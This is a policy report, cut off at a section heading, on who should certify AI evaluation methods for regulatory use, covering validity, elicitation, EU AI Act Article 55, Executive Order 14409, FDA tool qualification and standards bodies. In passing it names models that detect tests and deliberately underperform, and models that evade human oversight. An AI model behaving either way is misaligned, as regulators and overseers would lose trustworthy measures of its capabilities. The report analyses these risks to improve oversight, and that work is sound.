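# Who Should Certify That AI Evaluation Methods Are Fit for Regulatory Use

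## What certifying an evaluation method means

AI evaluations test what an AI system can do, such as break into a computer network, or how it tends to behave, such as how often it helps with dangerous requests. Developers first ran them to compare models and decide what to release. Governments now attach legal consequences to them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Several US states have also passed laws on independent AI audits.

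With penalties of that size, it matters whether the tests are good enough to justify them. An evaluation method is a defined procedure for measuring a property of an AI system. It covers the tasks, how the evaluator prompts and equips the model, the scoring, and the rule for interpreting the result. A method is fit for regulatory use if a regulator may base a stated decision on its results, and certifying a method means making an authoritative finding that it is fit. There is no settled answer on who should make that finding. The candidates are government AI institutes, standards bodies, the organisations that accredit testing laboratories, independent scientific panels, courts, and licensed private evaluators under an oversight board.

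### Four questions about a test

Certifying an evaluation method means judging that the method is sound. Arguments about AI testing often mix this question with three others: whether the evaluator is competent, whether the evaluator ran a particular test properly, and whether the AI system is acceptable. Drink-driving law handles the equivalent questions separately. An authority approves a type of breath-testing device, which corresponds to certifying a method. The police train the officer who uses the device, a calibration log shows whether it was working at the time of the test, and the legislature sets the alcohol limit.

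Institutions have made more progress on assessing the competence of AI evaluators than on assessing their methods. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an event report of October 2026, describes a workshop at which the Commission's AI Office proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The score would not cover the methods they use. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 in explaining that an evaluator's skill in applying a method does not establish that the method can support the conclusions people draw from it. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, find in *AI Certification* that the procedures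 for accrediting assessors and certifying products are largely ready for AI, but that these procedures still need agreed quantities to measure, thresholds at which a model would count as "robust", and validated test methods.

A judge can still learn something about a method's soundness from the competence and conduct of the people who run it. If two competent laboratories follow the same written method and get different answers, the method probably leaves too much to the person running it. Some methods may work only when skilled evaluators run them, and their certificates have to specify which evaluators qualify. A botched run counts against the evaluator unless several laboratories make the same mistake, in which case it counts against the method. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body re-examine finished evaluations, choosing some at random, some for their high stakes and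 some because of credible complaints. These reviews would also show which methods keep going wrong.

Whether a system is acceptable is a different kind of question, because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should set the criteria for which systems need independent testing, and that evaluators should not decide for themselves which risks warrant regulation.

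### The parts of fitness

Chemical safety testing has a formal process for validating a test method before regulators in different countries accept its results. AI has no settled equivalent, but it is fairly clear what such a process would have to establish.

Certification would start from a context of use, meaning the decision, type of system and conditions that the approval covers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI in regulatory decisions also ties the credibility of evidence to the context of use and sets no fixed performance score. Approval of a cyber test for deciding whether a chatbot needs extra safeguards would not extend to an agent that works for days with access to a live network. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that findings about an AI system should not transfer automatically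 to a new version, setting or group of users.

A method must also be valid, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary rulebook that developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can follow to show compliance with EU law. It divides validity into internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as science allows within the test setting, which requires enough tasks, no test questions in the model's training data, and repeated runs under varied conditions. External validity means that the results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Validating a method means showing both with evidence.

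An evaluation method is reliable if it gives about the same result for the same model, whoever runs and grades it. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes requiring higher reliability when the stakes are higher. Reliability is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means graders agree perfectly and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would produce. The proposed minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where a score decides deployment or legal compliance. High agreement does not prove validity, since graders can agree perfectly about the results of a badly built test.

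Certifying a method also requires knowing its error, meaning how often it goes wrong and in which direction. A cyber test can miss a dangerous capability or indicate one that the model lacks, and a regulator can allow for either mistake if its likely size is documented. Kalkar and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing guidance has applicants compare the predictions of reactor models with experimental data. Comparable data are scarce for the worst AI risks because nobody can stage a real attack on a power grid to check a test's prediction.

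The decision threshold is the score at which a legal consequence follows, together with a rule for scores near it. Lawmakers choose the level of risk, but whether a score of, say, 60% marks that level is a technical question and part of the method's fitness. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects any universal accuracy threshold for establishing validity. It proposes that an assessor justify the evidence required in each case by considering the claim, how severe and reversible errors would be, whom they would affect, and the feasible alternatives. It also proposes setting the standards of evidence before testing where feasible, so that no one can choose a standard to suit the score.

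Finally, a certificate needs an expiry date or a list of events that void it, because a test can stop being useful. El Filali and Bedar describe how benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, once drove progress for years but now go from impossible to saturated within months. A test is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Besides saturation, the events that void a certificate should include a leak of the tasks, a new class of tools, and signs that models detect the test and deliberately perform below their ability.

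### An invented example

In this invented example, a law demands extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more on a test of 100 hacking tasks. One evaluator gives a model basic tools, and it solves 52 tasks. Luck affects a score based on only 100 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 42% to 62%. Another evaluator gives the same model better tools, such as a debugger and a network scanner, and it solves 68 tasks, with an interval of roughly 59% to 77%.

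Whether the developer owes the safeguards depends on which tools count and on how the regulator reads the interval:

| Figure compared with the 60% line | Basic tools | Better tools |
|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 52%: no safeguards | 68%: safeguards |
| Top of the interval (caution first) | 62%: safeguards | 77%: safeguards |
| Bottom of the interval (proof first) | 42%: no safeguards | 59%: no safeguards |

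Both evaluators may be competent and have made no mistakes. A longer test would reduce only the role of luck. With 400 tasks, a score of 52% would have an interval of about 47% to 57%, entirely below the threshold, but a model with the better tools could still be expected to score around 68%.

The difference between 52% and 68% comes from elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions carefully crafted prompts and access to external tools among the ways to improve a model's performance after training. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* tends to favour the higher score, because its signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to the risk, and must match the tools the model is likely to have in ordinary use. If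 the attackers could get the debugger and the scanner, 68% is the better figure. But the developer is the first to judge how skilled and well equipped those attackers are.

A single scoring rule can matter as much as the tools. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, discusses OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. When such a model refuses a task in a capability test, it may be unable or unwilling to do it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's capability but makes it less likely that testers miss a dangerous capability. Martino Lena calls this defensible but objects that OpenAI's report does not identify it as a choice about which error to prefer. In the invented case, if eight of the 48 tasks that the model failed with basic tools were refusals, OpenAI's rule would raise the score from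 52% to 60% and the safeguards would apply.

So someone has to rule on the tools, the refusals and the interval, and preferably before anyone knows the score.

### The gap in Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". These are roughly the models at the frontier of capability, whose effects on public health, safety or security could spread at scale. The article does not list the protocols that qualify or name a body to approve them in advance. Providers may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard made at the Commission's request) is published. A provider that follows neither must demonstrate another adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

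The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets out qualities that a method or an evaluation should have, but leaves providers to choose methods that have them. The criteria include internal validity, external validity, reproducibility, and elicitation that is at least state of the art. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and it requires outside evaluators unless a provider has searched and failed to appoint qualified ones. Its glossary defines "best practice" as what model providers accept as best, and "state of the art" as the forefront that goes beyond best practice. The baseline therefore depends partly on the practices of the regulated companies, although the AI Office can ask them to justify their choices.

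El Filali and Bedar see this vagueness as deliberate, because evaluation changes so fast that detailed rules would soon be obsolete. The drawback, they say, is that providers have to define and carry out the duty while evaluation practice is still in dispute. Martino Lena also doubts that regulators should set fixed safety standards, and suggests that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of the points at which developers make value-laden choices, so that each provider has to declare its own choices. Others could then see and contest a decision like OpenAI's treatment of refusals, but the taxonomy would not settle the dispute. If the Commission fines a company for an inadequate protocol, it will have to explain why the protocol was inadequate, and that explanation will amount to a ruling on the method.

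Such disputes may arise soon. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Unless someone else takes on the job of judging evaluation methods, the Commission will end up doing it during enforcement, one case at a time and after the developer has already run the test.

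### How sound current methods are

None of this would matter much if ordinary evaluation practice were solid. Research from 2026 suggests that it is not.

Record-keeping is the best-documented weakness. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt template or the sampling settings. Missing details do not make a test invalid, but they prevent others from checking whether it is valid. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

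Caban gives evidence of flaws in the tests themselves. Of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover the main ways in which evaluations fail, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Caban also cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. In one documented failure, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. Another cited study mapped 194,955 public benchmark questions against the capabilities that concern EU regulators and found none that covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

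Caban also argues that such flaws compound. If poor tasks reduce an evaluation's validity by 30%, unrealistic simulation by 20% and faulty grading by 25%, only 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a heuristic, and the percentages are illustrative. The heuristic explains why a judge who inspects only the grading could pass a method that fails for other reasons.

The danger for regulators is approving a system because of a test score that reveals little about it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a system that does well on a saturated or strategically designed test may have capabilities and risks very different from those its score suggests. Most of this evidence comes from public benchmarks. The private tests that developers run for cyber or biological risks may well be better, but outsiders can rarely tell.

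### Four yardsticks for a judge

The candidates for the job differ most on independence, expertise, capture risk and speed.

Independence means not depending on, or being controlled by, anyone with a stake in the decision. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires independent evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach their conclusions free from its control. A body that certifies evaluation methods needs the same independence from governments, which may want a domestic company to pass or a troublesome one to fail.

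Expertise means knowledge of measurement, AI systems and the hazard in question, along with enough access to use that knowledge. In the invented case, the judge would have to know what tools real attackers have, and would probably want to see the model's failed attempts as well as its score.

A certifying body is captured when its decisions shift towards the interests of those it judges, or of whoever controls its budget and appointments. Independence is the body's formal separation from those interests, while capture risk is the chance that its decisions will favour them anyway. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on how far today's small pool of evaluators shares social circles, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with staff at the leading companies. A panel drawn from that pool could satisfy every conflict-of-interest rule and still judge a familiar method too leniently.

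Speed covers both the time a judge takes to approve a new method and the time it takes to withdraw a failed one. When benchmarks saturate in months, a two-year approval process would certify tests that no longer distinguish between models. Slow withdrawal may be worse, because a regulator that knows it has no approved test is at least not relying on a failed one.

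## The case for government AI institutes

A government AI institute is a public technical body that tests advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. The European Commission's AI Office does similar technical work and enforces the EU AI Act. These bodies have no models to sell, and some have years of experience running evaluations. The best argument for letting them certify methods is based on how governments inspect other dangerous industries.

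### Lessons from other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. The paper examines who develops the audit method, who collects the evidence and who judges it in each regime. In aviation, the public regulator is heavily involved in all three tasks. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the regulator checks only the auditors.

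Stein and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what they call criticality. An audit is critical if a failure could badly hurt third parties, the risks are poorly understood, a company's claims are costly to verify, and the auditor has to see sensitive information. Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries that ranked high on these factors and in which a few large companies dominated the market.

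From this pattern they derive a three-step logic for policymakers:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical. If so, the auditor must be a public body or someone a public body appoints. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only if the risks are well understood and the test procedure is standardised.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large volume of audits that involve no sensitive information favours private firms.
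3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

Private auditors under public oversight could check how an AI company is governed, handle most of its security audits and run simple benchmarks through a model's ordinary interface. Public bodies would be directly involved in tests of critical risks that require deeper access, such as access to the model's internal workings. Few people should see the results of such a test, because it can produce a working method of attack. These tests also have no standard procedure that a private tester could be held to, and a tester selected by the developer has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be selected again.

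Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a government institute may avoid the trouble public bodies usually have expanding as their workload grows. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues similarly, in discussing a proposal for private assessors, that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market. Some tests may also be impossible without a government, because evaluators would need a security clearance to check the answers. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, quotes the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, who gives the example of testing whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

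Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of these regimes works. They describe who audits what, and make the large assumption that governance is effective when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's conditions. Aviation is one of their examples of heavy public involvement, yet US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which later crashed twice, killing 346 people.

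It is also unclear where AI belongs in their comparison. They rated each industry's conditions from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and averaged the ratings. Nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, aviation 2.43, power grid cybersecurity 1.86 and company accounts 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so it could rank below power grid cybersecurity or above nuclear cybersecurity.

Another difficulty is that the study mostly concerns who should run tests and judge the results. Stein and colleagues expect every type of auditor to help develop the methods. Their evidence therefore supports public bodies as testers more directly than as certifiers of methods. The two roles are linked because testing gives public bodies experience they can use to judge methods. In several of the industries studied, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned from continued access to company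 information. That helped them write more standardised guidelines, and over time private auditors could take over some of the work. On this view, a government institute should judge evaluation methods early on because it will have seen many of them fail.

### The powers and record of the institutes

AISI has the strongest testing record of the three but cannot compel a developer to do anything. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It publishes some of its methods, including the elicitation protocol mentioned earlier and Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their leading models in mid-2026 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. AISI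 also contributes its work to regulation and cooperates with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so its opinion of a method is influential even though no law requires anyone to accept it.

CAISI has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Gold reports that it has roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, whereas Stein and colleagues estimate that a US body with this job would need hundreds of staff. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) puts its public record at more than 40 evaluations. In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

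By November, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. The Associated Press found that CAISI's staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, although a bill before the House would do so.

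Test results can count for little without legal authority behind them. Earlier in 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline over fears about their hacking abilities. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before. Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

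The AI Office, by contrast, has strong powers but a short record. Besides the fines and market restrictions described earlier, the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission has been able to use these powers only since August 2026.

None of the three has a general power to approve an evaluation method. AISI can recommend one, and CAISI can develop one and offer it as guidance. The Commission comes closer, because it can update the benchmarks and indicators that help determine which models count as posing systemic risk, and it can give a code of practice legal validity across the EU. But neither step certifies a particular test for a particular decision, and the Commission has no procedure for approving submitted methods in advance.

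### Executive Order 14409

The official whose role comes closest to approving AI evaluation methods works at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that gathers electronic intelligence and protects government networks. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a system for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with the Pentagon acting through the NSA. The order does not mention CAISI, but it requires consultation with CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

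The system starts with a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the Director of the NSA sets the score or other threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In this report's terms, the benchmark is an evaluation method, and the Director sets its decision threshold.

A developer can then ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners are organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. This limited release may come well before the public one.

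The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model".

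The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Its tests assess offensive cyber capability, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Semafor reported that the framework was expected to resemble existing evaluations, and that even the leading developers had not seen the details before the White House called them to a briefing. That preview largely excluded open-source developers, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), and a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the document. The White House still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

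The scheme's one clear merit as a way of certifying a method is its narrow context of use. The benchmark exists to decide which models the government should examine early. Outsiders can check almost nothing else. There is no public evidence that the benchmark predicts success in real attacks, that two teams would get the same score, or that its errors are small, and the threshold is secret. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost anyone, so the benchmark may be excellent, but developers can't verify that.

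### One agency in two roles

Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects to this arrangement in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She argues that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. The people who built the benchmark would have to notice any flawed tasks in it themselves.

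The order is less definite than Liu suggests. It assigns the Director the "determination", which most naturally refers to the threshold, and leaves "the Federal Government" to decide whether a given model is covered. The difference may be slight in practice, because whoever runs a classified benchmark needs the NSA's cooperation, and no one outside the participating agencies has a right to examine the benchmark.

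Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate qualified federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, work for government sponsors under long-term agreements. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud computing services in a similar way. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts. Their agreements also restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers.

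The proposal guards well against influence from developers but less well against influence from government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would choose and pay the laboratories that check one of its own agencies. A centre might hesitate to call an important sponsor's benchmark unsound.

If the centres only ran the NSA's benchmark on new models, they would catch badly run tests but could repeat any flaw in the benchmark itself. To certify the method, they would need to see the benchmark's tasks, try them on models of known ability, and report on validity and error before the threshold took effect. Liu describes the centres as assessors of evaluation standards, which could include this work, but much of her argument is about assessing models.

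The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also recommends dividing the functions of any oversight body. It warns that there is no settled science for assessing frontier AI, a problem that applies to a public institute as much as to anyone else.

### How much has to stay secret

There are good reasons to classify a cyber benchmark. Realistic tasks can amount to attack plans, and they may reveal what the NSA knows about foreign hackers' methods. An adversary who learns what the government tests for will know what to hide. Publication could also ruin the test, since the tasks might end up in a model's training data.

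In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) uses the history of cryptography to argue that CAISI should publish a tier of evaluations alongside the classified one, with biodefence and child safety among the first subjects. He points out that the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and that NIST chose its new quantum-resistant ones in an open process, which is why people trust them. Taylor helped set up the government's AI testing programme at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company.

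The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because test questions lose their value once the model has seen them, while a good cipher stays secure even when attackers know exactly how it works. But an institute could keep the questions secret and still publish most of its method, including the tools it gives the model, the scoring rule, the treatment of refusals, the agreement between graders and the known error. Outside experts could then find many of the important faults.

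Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes another compromise. The government would keep its detailed hacking tests classified but publish a simple measure of computing power or capability, so that developers could tell whether a review applied to them. Export controls on computer chips already use public measures such as processor speed. The published measure would give developers some certainty, but they still could not judge the classified tests.

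### How the FDA approves measuring tools

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer precedent, because it approves measuring tools as well as drugs. These "drug development tools" help researchers find out whether a medicine is safe or effective. They include biomarkers (measurable signs of processes in the body), patient questionnaires and animal models. When the FDA "qualifies" a tool, it finds that companies and the agency can rely on it for a stated context of use. Any company can then use the tool for that purpose without proving its suitability again.

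A qualification can have strict limits. The FDA has qualified kidney volume, measured from scans, for choosing patients for trials in an inherited kidney disease, because patients with larger kidneys are more likely to decline quickly. A company cannot use that qualification to present smaller kidneys as proof that its drug works.

Since a law of 2016, the process has had three stages, each with a target for the FDA's review:

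| Stage | What the applicant submits | Target for review |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | The tool, the need for it and the proposed context of use | 3 months |
| Qualification plan | The existing evidence and the studies that would fill the gaps | 6 months |
| Full qualification package | The complete evidence | 10 months |

The FDA's targets add up to 19 months, but it often misses them, and applicants may need years between stages to carry out the studies. By mid-2025 the FDA had qualified only eight biomarkers, most of them before the 2016 law.

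Approvals are rare partly because qualification is optional. A company can instead persuade the FDA to accept a tool for a single drug application, which may be quicker and does not benefit competitors. AI developers would have the same incentive, since a company that paid to validate a cyber test for regulatory use would also be helping its rivals. This is a good reason for a public institute to do the validation at public expense.

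The FDA's approach would need changes to work for AI. Human kidneys do not change between trials, but a new AI model can make a set of hacking tasks useless within months. An AI institute would therefore do better to qualify a procedure, including rules for replacing old tasks, than a fixed list of tasks. It would also need a law that gives its approval an effect on regulatory decisions, as the FDA has but CAISI does not.

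The FDA's separation between developing a method and judging it could carry over unchanged. With drug tools, an outside applicant usually develops the method and gathers the evidence, and the FDA judges it. Liu finds this separation missing at the NSA.

### The invented cyber test before an institute

In the invented case, the law requires extra safeguards for models that score 60% or more on the hacking test. Suppose it also lets a government institute qualify the test. The context of use would be the decision about whether a model needs those safeguards.

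The institute would first decide which tools the model should have during testing. It could ask the country's cyber-defence agency what real attackers use and, if they use debuggers and network scanners, require evaluators to provide them. The model's 52% result with basic tools would then no longer count. A private evaluator could make the same decision, but it would know less about attackers and couldn't require others to follow it.

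With deep enough access, the institute could also handle refusals more easily by testing a version of the model that the developer had not trained to refuse. Most of the eight refused tasks would then end in success or failure, and nobody would have to guess how to count them.

The interval around the model's 68% score with better tools would still include the threshold, so the institute could require 400 tasks. If the model again scored 68%, the interval would shrink to about 63% to 73%, and the safeguards would apply under any of the three readings discussed earlier. If a model scored 61%, even 400 tasks would not show which side of the threshold it was on, and the legislature or the regulator would have to choose which error to risk.

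The developer's ability to challenge a test would then depend on what it was allowed to see. Under an FDA-style process, it could read the rules on tools and refusals before the test and challenge them with evidence. Executive Order 14409 has the agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer might learn that its model was covered without learning that the result depended on a network scanner.

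## The case for standards bodies

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer may never learn how the government tested its model. A standards body would instead publish a method that any competent laboratory could follow. Standards bodies write technical rules by committee and consensus. The main international ones for AI are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up their own joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021.

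### Why agreement might produce good tests

Supporters of standards bodies point to the range of people who can take part. Companies, public authorities, universities, trade unions and consumer groups can send experts to help draft a standard, and outsiders can comment before it is final. A method that has survived objections from developers and their critics is harder to dismiss as the invention of one agency. A presentation on JTC 21's work, published by the Council of the EU, calls consensus and the inclusion of different views crucial to high-quality standards, but says they take time.

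A standard can also work across borders. If laboratories in Germany and Singapore follow the same standard, each country's regulator has a reason to accept the other's results, and a developer need not prepare for a different cyber test in every market. World trade rules encourage this by requiring governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

Perhaps the best argument for standards bodies is that they already have a way to test measurement methods in other fields. Before standardising a test for the strength of concrete, for example, a committee can send identical samples to a dozen laboratories, have each one apply the draft method, and compare the results. The standard ISO 5725 explains how to run such trials. It distinguishes repeatability (how much results vary within one laboratory) from reproducibility (how much they vary between laboratories).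 AI evaluation needs similar trials because organisations often report different scores for the same model on the same measure.

### From proposal to published standard

An international standard normally goes through six steps:

1. A national standards body or another authorised organisation proposes the project, and the members of the relevant committee vote on whether to start it.
2. A working group of experts writes the first drafts.
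3. The committee's national members comment on the drafts until they broadly agree on the content.
4. National bodies vote on the draft in an enquiry, and members of the public can send comments through them.
5. The committee deals with the comments, and national bodies vote on the final text if it needs another ballot.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard. Members review it at least every five years and can confirm, revise or withdraw it.

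Only national bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, vote on drafts. At ISO, each has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. CEN and CENELEC give larger countries' votes more weight. Companies cannot vote, but their employees sit in the working groups and help decide how their national body will vote.

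ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee has to try to reconcile conflicting arguments, but it doesn't need unanimity, so a single objector cannot block a draft forever.

The European procedure also has a public enquiry and a formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that stakeholders in any CEN or CENELEC member country can comment in the enquiry without joining their national standards body.

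### Presumption of conformity

In the EU, a standard can acquire legal effects. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it, assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The text is then a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the company complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can still comply in other ways, but without the presumption.

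In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how it checks standards. Officials use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should be consistent with EU law without trying to interpret it, and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and appropriate, so that they can show compliance in an objectively verifiable way.

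For the AI standards, the Commission's AI Office is doing the review itself, with help from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. A dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts in February 2025 and found several problems, including the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission also considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, could satisfy the EU AI Act's rules on quality management. It decided the standard was unsuitable, partly because "risk" means something different in it than in the Act.

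This check is the nearest thing the EU has to a procedure for certifying an evaluation method, but it falls short of the requirements for fitness set out earlier. None of the criteria the Commission describes explicitly calls for a measured error rate or for evidence that a test predicts behaviour outside the laboratory, although officials could read both into "appropriate". Under another criterion, requirements should apply to the product and not to a company's competence or resources. That is awkward for a hacking test, because the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill. Rules about that skill would have to come from elsewhere, such as laboratory accreditation.

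The Commission can also correct a mistake after it has cited a standard. If a member state or the European Parliament formally objects, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. It can write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies deliver an inadequate standard, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

### What the committees have written

By late 2026 there were many official documents on how to test AI, but most described how to organise and report testing, and very few specified a test with performance criteria.

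| Document | Status | Main content | Dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119, Part 2 | Published November 2025 | Choosing, planning and documenting tests according to risk | No specific test |
| ISO/IEC 42119, Part 3 | Final draft sent back to committee, October 2025 | Formal proofs, simulation and statistical evaluation | No specific test |
| ISO/IEC 42119, Part 7 | Part of a series still in development in July 2026 | Conducting red-team exercises | Could help in finding them |
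| EN 18286 (JTC 21) | Published 2026 | Quality management for high-risk AI | No |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, open for comment until March 2026 | Running and reporting automated benchmarks | Applicable to a hacking benchmark, but includes none |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Published February 2026 | Statistical analysis of benchmark scores | Applicable, but not tried on them |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts a general series of software-testing standards to AI. A team identifies the risks of its system, then chooses suitable tests, such as checks on data quality or model performance. Two competent laboratories could follow this procedure and run different tests.

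ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3* (2025) explicitly does not specify a single approach for all AI systems and covers benchmarking only in an "informative" annex, which contains no requirements. Its final draft went to a vote between July and September 2025, after which ISO referred it back to the subcommittee. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It comes closest to addressing the concerns about frontier models, but it is guidance that applies to any technology. Part 8 covers systems that generate text from prompts.

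JTC 21 has produced the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had cited EN 18286. Such a standard can make a company keep orderly testing procedures without settling whether the tests are valid.

Some unfinished projects come closer to evaluation methods. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards agency, lists drafts on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and language-processing systems. A JTC 21 draft covers cybersecurity, but the relevant part of the Act concerns protecting AI systems from attack, not whether they can carry one out.

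Even if JTC 21 finished all this work, the gap in Article 55 would remain. The Commission's request covers the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in critical infrastructure or the workplace, but not the evaluation duties of providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### NIST's guidance

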